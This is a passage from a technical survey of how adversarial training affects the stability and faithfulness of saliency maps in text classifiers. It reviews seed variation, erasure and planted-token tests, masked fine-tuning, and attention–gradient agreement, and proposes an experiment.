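4. Attack the predictions of every finished classifier, using an attack that played no part in its training. If the adversarially trained classifiers aren't clearly more robust, their maps can't show what robustness does to explanations.
5. Report accuracy on unaltered texts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* warns that a model's attributions may be most stable only after its accuracy has collapsed to chance. A classifier that ignores its input, for instance, has a perfectly steady gradient of zero.

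### How much maps vary between seeds

Two classifiers that differ only in their random seed can give quite different attribution maps. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and professional biographies, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. The classifiers in a pair had the same pretrained encoder and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top. Each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions, depending on the encoder and dataset.

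On texts where the predictions agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of tokens from each map and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 1, and two random maps would score about 0.14. The average score was 0.68 for gradient saliency, 0.65 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for IG. For IG on RoBERTa, it was between 0.35 and 0.51, so the two top quarters shared only about half to two thirds of their tokens.

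In one example, both classifiers labelled a review of a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One classifier's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie". The other's included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists.

These figures probably understate the usual variation. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two layers of the encoder, so the paired classifiers shared most of their weights, whereas adversarial training usually updates the whole network.

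High agreement between two classifiers' saliency maps does not prove that they learned the same thing. A trained classifier's saliency maps overlapped as much with those of a classifier with untrained top layers (0.69) as with those of its trained counterpart (0.68). Much of a saliency map seems to come from the pretrained encoder. For KernelSHAP, the overlap with the partly untrained classifier was only 0.29.

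Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied the effect of random seeds on a larger scale, with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset. They compared only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, on texts that all of them classified alike. When the task was to tell sentences with "John" from sentences with "James", the maps were nearly identical across seeds. When random words replaced "James", the maps for that class became less stable, with correlations of around 0.7, because no particular word marked the class.

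Real tasks can have the same asymmetry. An insult can mark a comment as toxic, but a comment is harmless mainly because it contains no insults. Stability scores should therefore be reported separately for each class. Otherwise, adversarial training could change the average score just by changing how many texts the classifier assigns to each class.

Requiring equal accuracy does not necessarily exclude many models. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), the 150 most accurate of 200 French news classifiers had accuracies between 95.0% and 96.6%, and the difference between the best and worst of these was not statistically significant.

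The variation between seeds determines how small an effect a study can detect. Suppose Kendall's tau between original and attacked maps has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. With five classifiers of each kind, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.07 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.02, the size of the average changes in Chen and Ji's IG results, would take about 100 classifiers of each kind. More test texts wouldn't solve this, because they only make each classifier's score more precise.

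The variation between seeds may depend on how a classifier is trained, so each kind of classifier needs its own estimate. For example, Li and colleagues found more agreement between seeds for REGEX than for standard training.

For long texts, scoring whole sentences instead of words can reduce the variation between explanations. In *More Than Words* (2021), the top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical for two BERT classifiers with different seeds on 53% of IMDB reviews. But a review has few sentences, so exact agreement is easier to reach than with words, and sentence scores can't show whether credit has moved between words in the same sentence.

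### Comparing stability

An explanation attack should be run separately on each classifier, because altered texts that change one classifier's saliency maps may barely affect another's. But each classifier is then tested on different altered texts, and some of these may be further from the originals than others. A fair test therefore also needs one set of original and altered texts that is used for every classifier.

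Half of these fixed pairs should come from attacks on the standard classifiers and half from attacks on the adversarially trained ones, because pairs made by attacking only one kind of classifier would probably favour the other. The comparison should include only pairs on which every classifier keeps its prediction. A limit on how much the class score may change, as Kiourti and colleagues propose for images, would also exclude pairs that preserve the label but remove most of the evidence for it.

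Random substitutions that change the same number of words as the attack show whether any gain in attribution stability is specific to attacks. If adversarial training raises the correlation between the original and perturbed saliency maps from 0.5 to 0.6 under attack, and from 0.7 to 0.8 under random substitutions, the maps have become more stable in general, with no sign of extra protection against attacks.

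A comparison should report the distance between attribution maps and the similarity between texts in separate columns. Their ratio can improve solely because the attack made larger edits, as happened with IG on discharge summaries in the DARE results.

All the maps also need the same normalization. If training halves every attribution score, the L2 distance between the original and attacked maps halves too, even though the relative importance of the words is just as unstable. Adversarial training may shrink scores in this way because it penalizes large gradients.

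### Erasure scores relative to random rankings

Comparing an erasure score with the score of random rankings on the same classifier removes some of the differences between classifiers. In the following invented example, masking a word in "a clever, moving film" always lowers the confidence by a fixed amount:

| Masked word | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "clever" | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "moving" | 0.25 | 0.10 |
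| "film" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.10 | 0 |

Suppose A's attribution map ranks the words "film", "clever", "a", "moving". Masking them one at a time in that order lowers A's confidence by a cumulative 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80, which average 0.50. B's map ranks the words correctly, as "clever", "moving", "film", "a". Its cumulative drops are 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.375.

| Average drop | Classifier A | Classifier B |
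|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Map minus random | 0 | 0.125 |
| Best possible ranking | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

Classifier A has a higher raw score than B only because it loses more confidence when any word is removed. A's saliency map is no better than a random ranking of the words, while B's is clearly better than random.

Subtracting the random score isn't always enough, because even perfect maps can beat random rankings by different margins, here 0.0625 for A and 0.125 for B. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the worst and best possible rankings for the same classifier and text:

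(score − worst) / (best − worst)

The worst ranking scores 0.4375 for A and 0.125 for B, so A's original map gets 0.5 and B's gets 1. A perfect map gets 1 for either classifier.

Trying every ranking is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds rankings word by word and keeps only the few most promising. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. AG News needed a much wider search, perhaps because some of its words have an effect only when they are removed together.

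The rescaling often changed which classifier seemed to have the more faithful maps. On AG News, the classifiers' comprehensiveness rankings before and after rescaling had a Kendall's tau of only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods changed much less. But rescaling can't make masked text familiar to a classifier, and Crothers and colleagues advise against any comparison that assumes different classifiers respond consistently to such text. Three other tests are designed to avoid this problem.

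### Planting a word that the classifier must use

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to rely on invented tokens. They inserted the tokens into copies of training texts and labelled each copy according to its tokens. Adding these copies made the training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token means positive and another negative. In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

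Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On test texts whose labels depended only on these tokens, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained without the planted data scored 50%. A faithful map should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens on SST-2, counting the top token when a single token was planted and the top two when an ordered pair was planted. IG uses a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM.

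| Method | BERT, single | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The test suits comparisons between classifiers because it needs no masking and scores a saliency map against words the model is known to rely on. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotations alone can't provide this kind of ground truth.

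The choice of attribution method matters for the comparison. The gradient norm already finds nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, so it leaves adversarial training almost no room for improvement, while integrated gradients (IG) leaves more. A method can also suit one network much better than another, as the differences between BERT and the LSTM show, and the same could be true of two differently trained networks.

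A word-substitution attack must not replace the planted tokens during adversarial training. If it replaces them but keeps the label, the classifier may learn to ignore them, and a saliency map that gives them low scores would then be correct. For the same reason, every trained classifier has to pass the accuracy check on planted texts.

Bastings and colleagues ran each setting only once, so we can't tell how much their results vary between seeds. An artificial token that decides the label is also easier to find than the many weak clues in an ordinary review. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses a more natural shortcut, actors' names in film reviews. It trains 16 models, varying the actors' names and the shortcut frequency, so its setup could also be used to test models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

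### Masking words and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, retrain the classifier so that it has seen masked text in training. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution in every text, train a new classifier on the masked texts and use it to compute new attribution maps. They then mask another 10% and repeat until every token is masked. If the maps are faithful, performance should fall faster than when random tokens are masked.

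Computing new maps at each step accounts for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking only "great" leaves enough evidence for a positive prediction. The retrained classifier has to rely on "liked", so a faithful map should rank that word highly in the next round.

The final score compares two areas on a plot of performance against the share of masked tokens:

(area between the random curve and the map's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

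A score of 0% means the explanation is no better than random, and 100% means the first round of masking removed all the useful information. With RoBERTa on SST film reviews, IG scored 33% and the gradient norm scored 26%. The results depended heavily on the network. On SNLI, IG scored 57% with RoBERTa and −14% with an LSTM.

Each round of this test produces a new classifier, so the test evaluates the training procedure rather than a particular classifier. That is acceptable for studying whether adversarial training helps in general, but not for checking a classifier that a hospital already uses.

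Masking the words that saliency maps pick out can leak the labels. If the maps always pick out "bad" in negative reviews, masking removes the word there but may leave it in positive ones, so "bad" becomes a clue that a review is positive. This can make the maps look less faithful than they are, and the size of the effect may differ between standard and adversarial training.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Testing one attribution method at ten masking levels with five seeds requires about 50 retrained classifiers for each kind of training, and the random baseline requires about 50 more. Each adversarially trained classifier also needs new attacks on partly masked texts, which may have few words left to replace.

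### Training the classifier on masked text from the start

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the repeated retraining by masking tokens during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch unmasked and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. This took roughly twice as many epochs but did not lower average performance on unmasked text across 16 datasets.

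After masked fine-tuning, an ordinary erasure test can run on the finished classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also compared the network's activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. The test texts consistently looked like familiar input only with masked fine-tuning. An adversarially trained classifier would need its own check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also requires the attribution scores to predict the measured effects of masking within a set tolerance, which is stricter than requiring them to rank those effects correctly.

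On SST-2, with the same kind of area score as in the retraining test, the gradient norm scored 40%, IG without signs 45%, and IG with signs 106%. A score can exceed 100% because masking by a signed map can remove the evidence for the correct label and leave the evidence against it, which lowers accuracy below the level for fully masked text. Signed and unsigned maps therefore need separate comparisons.

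Masked fine-tuning could also hide the effect of adversarial training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note that it makes a classifier robust to missing information, and that gradient methods have worked better on robust image models. If masked fine-tuning already provides most of the benefit of adversarial training, the two kinds of classifier will look alike in this test even if they would differ without the masking. Both kinds still need it, because otherwise only one would be familiar with masked text.

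### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have used any of these three tests on adversarially trained text classifiers. A single experiment could combine planted tokens with masked fine-tuning. The retraining test takes more compute, so it could be kept for confirming a positive result.

The experiment would fine-tune BERT on SST-2 and IMDB with four kinds of training: standard training, training with extra non-adversarial texts, word-substitution adversarial training, and embedding-space adversarial training. All four would include texts with a planted ordered pair of tokens and mask half of each batch. With 20 seeds for each kind of training, this takes 80 classifiers per dataset, fewer than Loncour and colleagues trained. A second set of classifiers trained without masking would show whether masking changes the planted-token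 results.

Each classifier would get two faithfulness scores for IG and LIME, one for how often the maps rank the planted tokens highest and one for rescaled erasure on ordinary reviews. If both scores rise more with adversarial training than with the non-adversarial extra texts, the maps have probably become more faithful. If only the planted-token score rises, adversarial training may help people find simple shortcuts without making the maps of ordinary reviews more accurate. If only the erasure score rises, the retraining test would be worth the compute, because the planted tokens may have been too easy to find.

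## Whether the cleaner saliency maps of image models have a counterpart in text

The hope that adversarial training might improve explanations comes largely from work on image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss. These plots usually look like noise for networks with standard training, but for adversarially trained networks they showed shapes from the photograph, even though the training objective has no gradient term.

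Tsipras and colleagues explain the cleaner maps by arguing that a network that learns to ignore changes people don't notice, such as a slight change to every pixel, should come to rely on features that people rely on too. In text, this argument suits synonym swaps better than embedding shifts, because a reader can overlook the difference between "clever" and "smart" but never sees the embeddings.

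They also analyse an artificial task in which robustness changes which inputs matter. One input indicates the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly related to it. Suppose there are 1,600 weak inputs, which average 0.1 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of 1. A standard classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one by 0.2 reverses their average, and accuracy falls below 1%. Training against this attack produces a classifier that uses only the strong input and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Both classifiers are linear, so their saliency maps are their weights, which are spread over the 1,600 weak inputs in the standard classifier and concentrated on the strong input in the robust one.

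### Why a robust gradient resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a geometric explanation. Take a linear classifier with weights z that predicts one of two classes from the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of each input times its weight. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary, which is the smallest shift that can flip the prediction, is

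ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between x and z. The weights are also the gradient, so the classifier is most robust at x when its gradient points in the same direction as the image. For an image with two pixels of brightness 3 and 4, weights of (5, 0) give a distance of 3. Weights of (3, 4) give a distance of 5, the maximum, and the saliency map is then a copy of the image.

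For a general score function Ψ, Etmann and colleagues define alignment as

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

In the linear case, α and ρ are equal. Adding a constant b to the score replaces this equality with the bound ρ ≤ α + |b| / ‖z‖, and a deep network has further terms that can make α and ρ differ.

To test the link in networks, they penalized the squared length of the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust without training on adversarial examples. They trained 16 classifiers of handwritten digits and seven of ImageNet photographs, varying the strength of the penalty. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary on ImageNet, while on the digits it rose at first and then levelled off.

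For individual ImageNet photographs, however, distance and alignment were not visibly correlated. The product ⟨x, ∇Ψ⟩ was centred near zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Alignment ignores the product's sign, so it can rise just because the products become more spread out. Etmann and colleagues suspect that the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more linear, which would bring them closer to the case where the theory holds exactly.

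A saliency map that aligned perfectly with the photograph would look clean, but it would not be a good explanation, because it wouldn't show which part of the photograph determined the class. Etmann and colleagues also caution against equating alignment with interpretability.

Alignment is even less useful for text. If the gradient were proportional to the embeddings, its L2 norm would rank the words by the length of their embeddings, whatever the class. In BERT, alignment measured at the summed word and position embeddings can't track robustness. BERT normalizes each of these vectors before its first layer, so doubling one has practically no effect on the output. The slope along the vector, and therefore the alignment, is practically zero however robust the classifier is.

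### Sparser maps with a possible cost in stability

Bhusal and colleagues measured several properties of saliency maps from image networks with standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's feature maps, which record where each learned pattern occurs in the image. This was meant to remove abrupt changes that make gradients unsteady.

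The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores, and lower values are better. The table gives the results for plain gradients on pictures of clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette).

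| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets but worsened ROS. Sparsity changed least on ImageNette, where the training also added little robustness (accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%). Smoothing preserved the sparsity and partly reversed the worsening in ROS, though very little on CIFAR-10. The pattern was the same for IG.

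The worse ROS values may exaggerate how unstable the adversarially trained networks' maps are. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so the same change in the map gives a worse value. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, the adversarially trained networks had steadier maps than the standard ones.

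In text, a "cleaner" saliency map could be one that highlights fewer words, one on which attention and gradients agree, or one that highlights the words a person would mark. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

### Fewer highlighted words

The theory behind sparse image maps depends on which attack the network trains against. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks and an objective closely related to adversarial training. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the radius of the attack shrinks. In this limit, training selects a classifier that has the lowest possible ordinary loss and, among all such classifiers, minimizes

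average of ‖∇f(x)‖⋆ + α × (complexity of f)

α is a constant that sets the weight of complexity, and ‖·‖⋆ is the dual norm, which gives the largest first-order change in the output that an attack of size 1 can cause. Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel separately. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute slopes, which favours sparse maps, as the penalty on absolute weights does in one-layer networks.

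The theorem allows other norms, and attacks on text often correspond to these. Suppose a linear classifier reads a review in which "clever", "moving" and "witty" have input values of 2, 1 and 1. It has to reach a score of 6, and training chooses the weights that lose the least score under attack:

| What the attacker may do | Best weights | Share of the score from each word |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every word by up to 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
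| Shift the whole text by a total length (L2 norm) of 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| Divide a total shift of 1 among the words | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 50%, 25%, 25% |

Only training against the attack that shifts every word produces a sparse map. FreeLB and the method of Miyato and colleagues limit the length of the shift for the whole text, as in the middle row. Word-substitution attacks change a few words a lot and the rest not at all, which is closest to the last row. These attacks easily fool a classifier that relies on one word, so training against them should encourage it to rely on several.

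SMART limits the shift in each embedding coordinate separately, like the image attacks. Its penalty would favour gradients with few non-zero coordinates, but these could still be scattered over all the words. An attack would need a separate limit on the length of each word's shift to favour gradients concentrated on a few words.

Real classifiers are not linear and use the same weights for many texts, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it gives no reason to expect that adversarial training generally makes word maps sparser, and it suggests that training against word substitution makes them less sparse.

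*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* describes a controlled experiment on a language model that used a separate limit for each token but counted internal features instead of words. A standard model and an adversarially trained one both started from GPT-2 Small and continued training on the same billion tokens. Both identified the indirect object of a sentence with over 99% accuracy. Across 1,000 prompts, 1,196 features were active at the relevant positions in the adversarially trained model and 1,612 in the standard one.

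On a second task, the models had to complete a year with a number greater than the one given. The robust model again had fewer active features, 360 against 563, but it also scored lower on the task, 0.44 against 0.67. The author cautions that the lower feature count may reflect this weaker performance. That caveat doesn't apply to the indirect-object task, where the models did equally well.

Even there, the lower count may not make the explanation of a single prompt shorter. The autoencoders that extract the features select about 32 per token on average for both models, so the robust model may use a similar number on each prompt but reuse the same ones more often.

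The same paper also searched for the smallest part of each network that could reproduce its behaviour on the indirect-object task. To recover 90% of the behaviour, the robust model needed 1,000 connections between components and the standard model needed 4,000. At 95%, they needed 2,000 and 16,000. But at 70%, the robust model needed 1,000 and the standard model only 512, so which model looks simpler depends on how much of the behaviour has to be reproduced. A model can also process a sentence with fewer features and still draw on just as many of its words.

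### Agreement between attention and gradients

Kitada and Iyatomi measured how closely attention weights agree with gradient importance in BiLSTM networks with standard training and three main kinds of adversarial training. The first column of adversarial results below is for training on shifted embeddings, as in Miyato and colleagues' method. Attention AT instead shifts the attention scores that the network turns into weights, in the direction that most raises the loss. Attention iAT builds its shifts from the differences between words' attention scores, which tends to widen those differences.

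The values are average Pearson correlations. The first four datasets are for classification, the next four for answering questions, and the last two for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Standard | Embeddings shifted | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
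| AG News | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| CNN news | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.514 | 0.589 |
| SNLI | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| MultiNLI | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

Training on shifted embeddings raised the correlation on eight of the ten datasets, but of the four classification datasets, only IMDB showed a clear gain. The other three changed by less than 0.01, and two of those changes were negative.

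The correlation between attention and gradients rose most on the second bAbI task (questions about short artificial stories), where accuracy also rose from 45.1% to 79.5%. The standard network had learned this task poorly, and the correlation may have been weak for that reason alone. If so, any training that taught the network the task might have raised the correlation.

Attention iAT had the highest correlation on every dataset. Better accuracy alone doesn't explain this. Random shifts of the attention scores also improved accuracy but lowered the correlation on eight datasets, so the direction of the shifts matters. On SST, for example, random shifts gave an F1 score of 81.9 and a correlation of 0.53, while Attention AT gave an F1 score of 81.7 and a correlation of 0.85.

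It is much less clear that higher agreement makes either map more faithful. Suppose a network adds up one representation per word, each multiplied by a fixed attention weight, and each representation depends only on its own word. The gradient at each word is then proportional to its attention weight. If the representations are also about equally sensitive to their words, attention and gradient size will agree closely whichever words have the largest weights. Moving most of the weight from "waste" to "was" would move the gradient there too. The correlation would stay high, but both maps would now highlight a word that gives no information about the film.

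More concentrated maps can also raise the correlation. Like the cosine, the Pearson correlation is close to 1 when both maps give most of the score to the same word, even if they rank the other words in opposite orders. Kitada and Iyatomi reasonably chose Pearson because the order of unimportant words is noisy. But they also observe that Attention AT tends to focus on a few words, so part of its gain may come from this concentration.

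In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) extended the method to unlabelled text. Virtual adversarial training on the embeddings gave correlations of 0.779 on SST, 0.853 on IMDB and 0.831 on AG News, all higher than with ordinary adversarial training on the embeddings.

The follow-up lists 0.852 for the standard network on SST, but the first paper lists 0.652 with the same F1 score. The higher value is probably a copying error, since both papers also report it for Attention AT on SST. If 0.852 were correct, both kinds of embedding-space training would have made agreement on SST worse.

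On these datasets, the virtual adversarial networks also trained on five to eight times as many unlabelled texts as labelled ones, while the standard network used no unlabelled texts. When Kitada and Iyatomi picked unlabelled texts similar to the labelled ones, the correlation for the attention version on SST rose from 0.898 to 0.927, but its F1 score barely changed. The extra text could therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of the adversarial shifts.

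### What people make of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the gradient maps for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10. Without knowing which network had produced each map, the students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Question | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
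|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of students chose the smoothed adversarial map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the unsmoothed adversarial map, and 15% chose the standard one. They often described the standard maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

This is good evidence that people prefer the maps, but their trust may be misplaced. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points on both datasets, yet trust rose by one point on the scale. The ratings are also weak evidence that the maps are faithful. On FMNIST, an erasure test gave plain gradients almost the same score for the standard network (0.22) as for the adversarially trained one (0.21).

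In text, researchers can compare a map with human rationales, passages that annotators marked as reasons for the label. Kitada and Iyatomi did this for film reviews, using networks that had never trained on rationales:

| Training | Area under the precision–recall curve | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.326 | 0.563 |
| Virtual adversarial, embeddings | 0.349 | 0.581 |
| Virtual adversarial, attention | 0.403 | 0.646 |
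| Virtual adversarial, attention differences | 0.417 | 0.651 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale word gets more attention than a randomly chosen other word, so a random map would score 50%. Training on shifted embeddings raised this chance only from 56.3% to 58.1%, and the extra unlabelled text may explain even that. Shifting attention raised it more. Both versions with shifted attention also used unlabelled text, but so did the network with shifted embeddings, so the extra text alone doesn't explain their lead over it.

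Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, make the stronger claim that robust models lead to better rationales. Their system, AT-BMC, uses one BERT encoder with two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that marks the words in the rationale. AT-BMC learns to mark words from human rationales, so its highlighted words are a prediction of what an annotator would mark. They are not an attribution map of the classifier, and they could match the annotators' choices perfectly even if the label depended on other words.

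AT-BMC combines two kinds of adversarial training. One adds copies of the training texts with changed names, places or numbers, leaving the rationale itself untouched. The other shifts the embeddings, in much the same way as FreeLB. Li, Hu and colleagues retrained the system without each part and measured token F1, the F1 score for the marked words. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Training | Film reviews | MultiRC (questions about a passage) |
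|---|---|---|
| Full AT-BMC | 50.6 | 57.3 |
| Without altered texts | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Without embedding shifts | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Without either | 47.7 | 54.7 |

Using both parts together adds nearly three points, which is large compared with the spread of about half a point between seeds. On film reviews, though, each part alone adds less than half a point. Li, Hu and colleagues call the two parts complementary but don't explain why they help so much more together.

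The gain may come from the extra training data rather than from robustness. Only 1,200 film reviews in the training set had human rationales, and the altered copies added 1,198 more, almost doubling the examples for the rationale task. Changing names at random might have worked equally well, but no control experiment tested this.

The embedding shifts were also tiny, with a maximum length of 0.00001 for a whole text. The loss on a text shifted this little is almost the same as the loss on the original, so adding it to the objective may mainly have given the classification task more weight. That would fit the results on MultiRC, where removing the embedding shifts lowered classification accuracy from 67.7% to 63.6%.

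The evidence that AT-BMC is robust has a problem of its own. Li, Hu and colleagues attacked 100 film reviews with PWWS and report a success rate of 26.9%, against 96.7% for ordinary BERT. They also report that AT-BMC still classified 38 of the 100 reviews correctly after the attack. If attacks succeeded on 26.9% of the reviews that it had originally classified correctly, it must have started with only 52 correct:

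(52 − 38) / 52 = 26.9%

The TextFooler results, with 22 correct after the attack and a success rate of 57.7%, also imply that the model got 52 of 100 examples right before the attack, yet AT-BMC's reported test accuracy is 94%. Something probably went wrong in the attack experiment. A two-class model with 52% accuracy is hardly better than guessing, so a low attack success rate against it doesn't show useful robustness.

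Human rationales are an imperfect standard even for plausibility. Li, Hu and colleagues examined 50 of AT-BMC's results on film reviews and attributed 24% of the errors to incomplete annotation. In one review, the system marked both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotator had marked only the first. A score based on overlap counts the second as a mistake, although most readers would accept it as a reason.

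Two people also judged whether extracted rationales were relevant to the label, and found 45 of 50 relevant on one dataset and 47 of 50 on the other. Without the part of the system that matches the beginnings and ends of rationales, the numbers fell to 39 and 42. The judges didn't see rationales from a version without adversarial training, so we can't tell from their ratings whether that training made the highlighted words more convincing.
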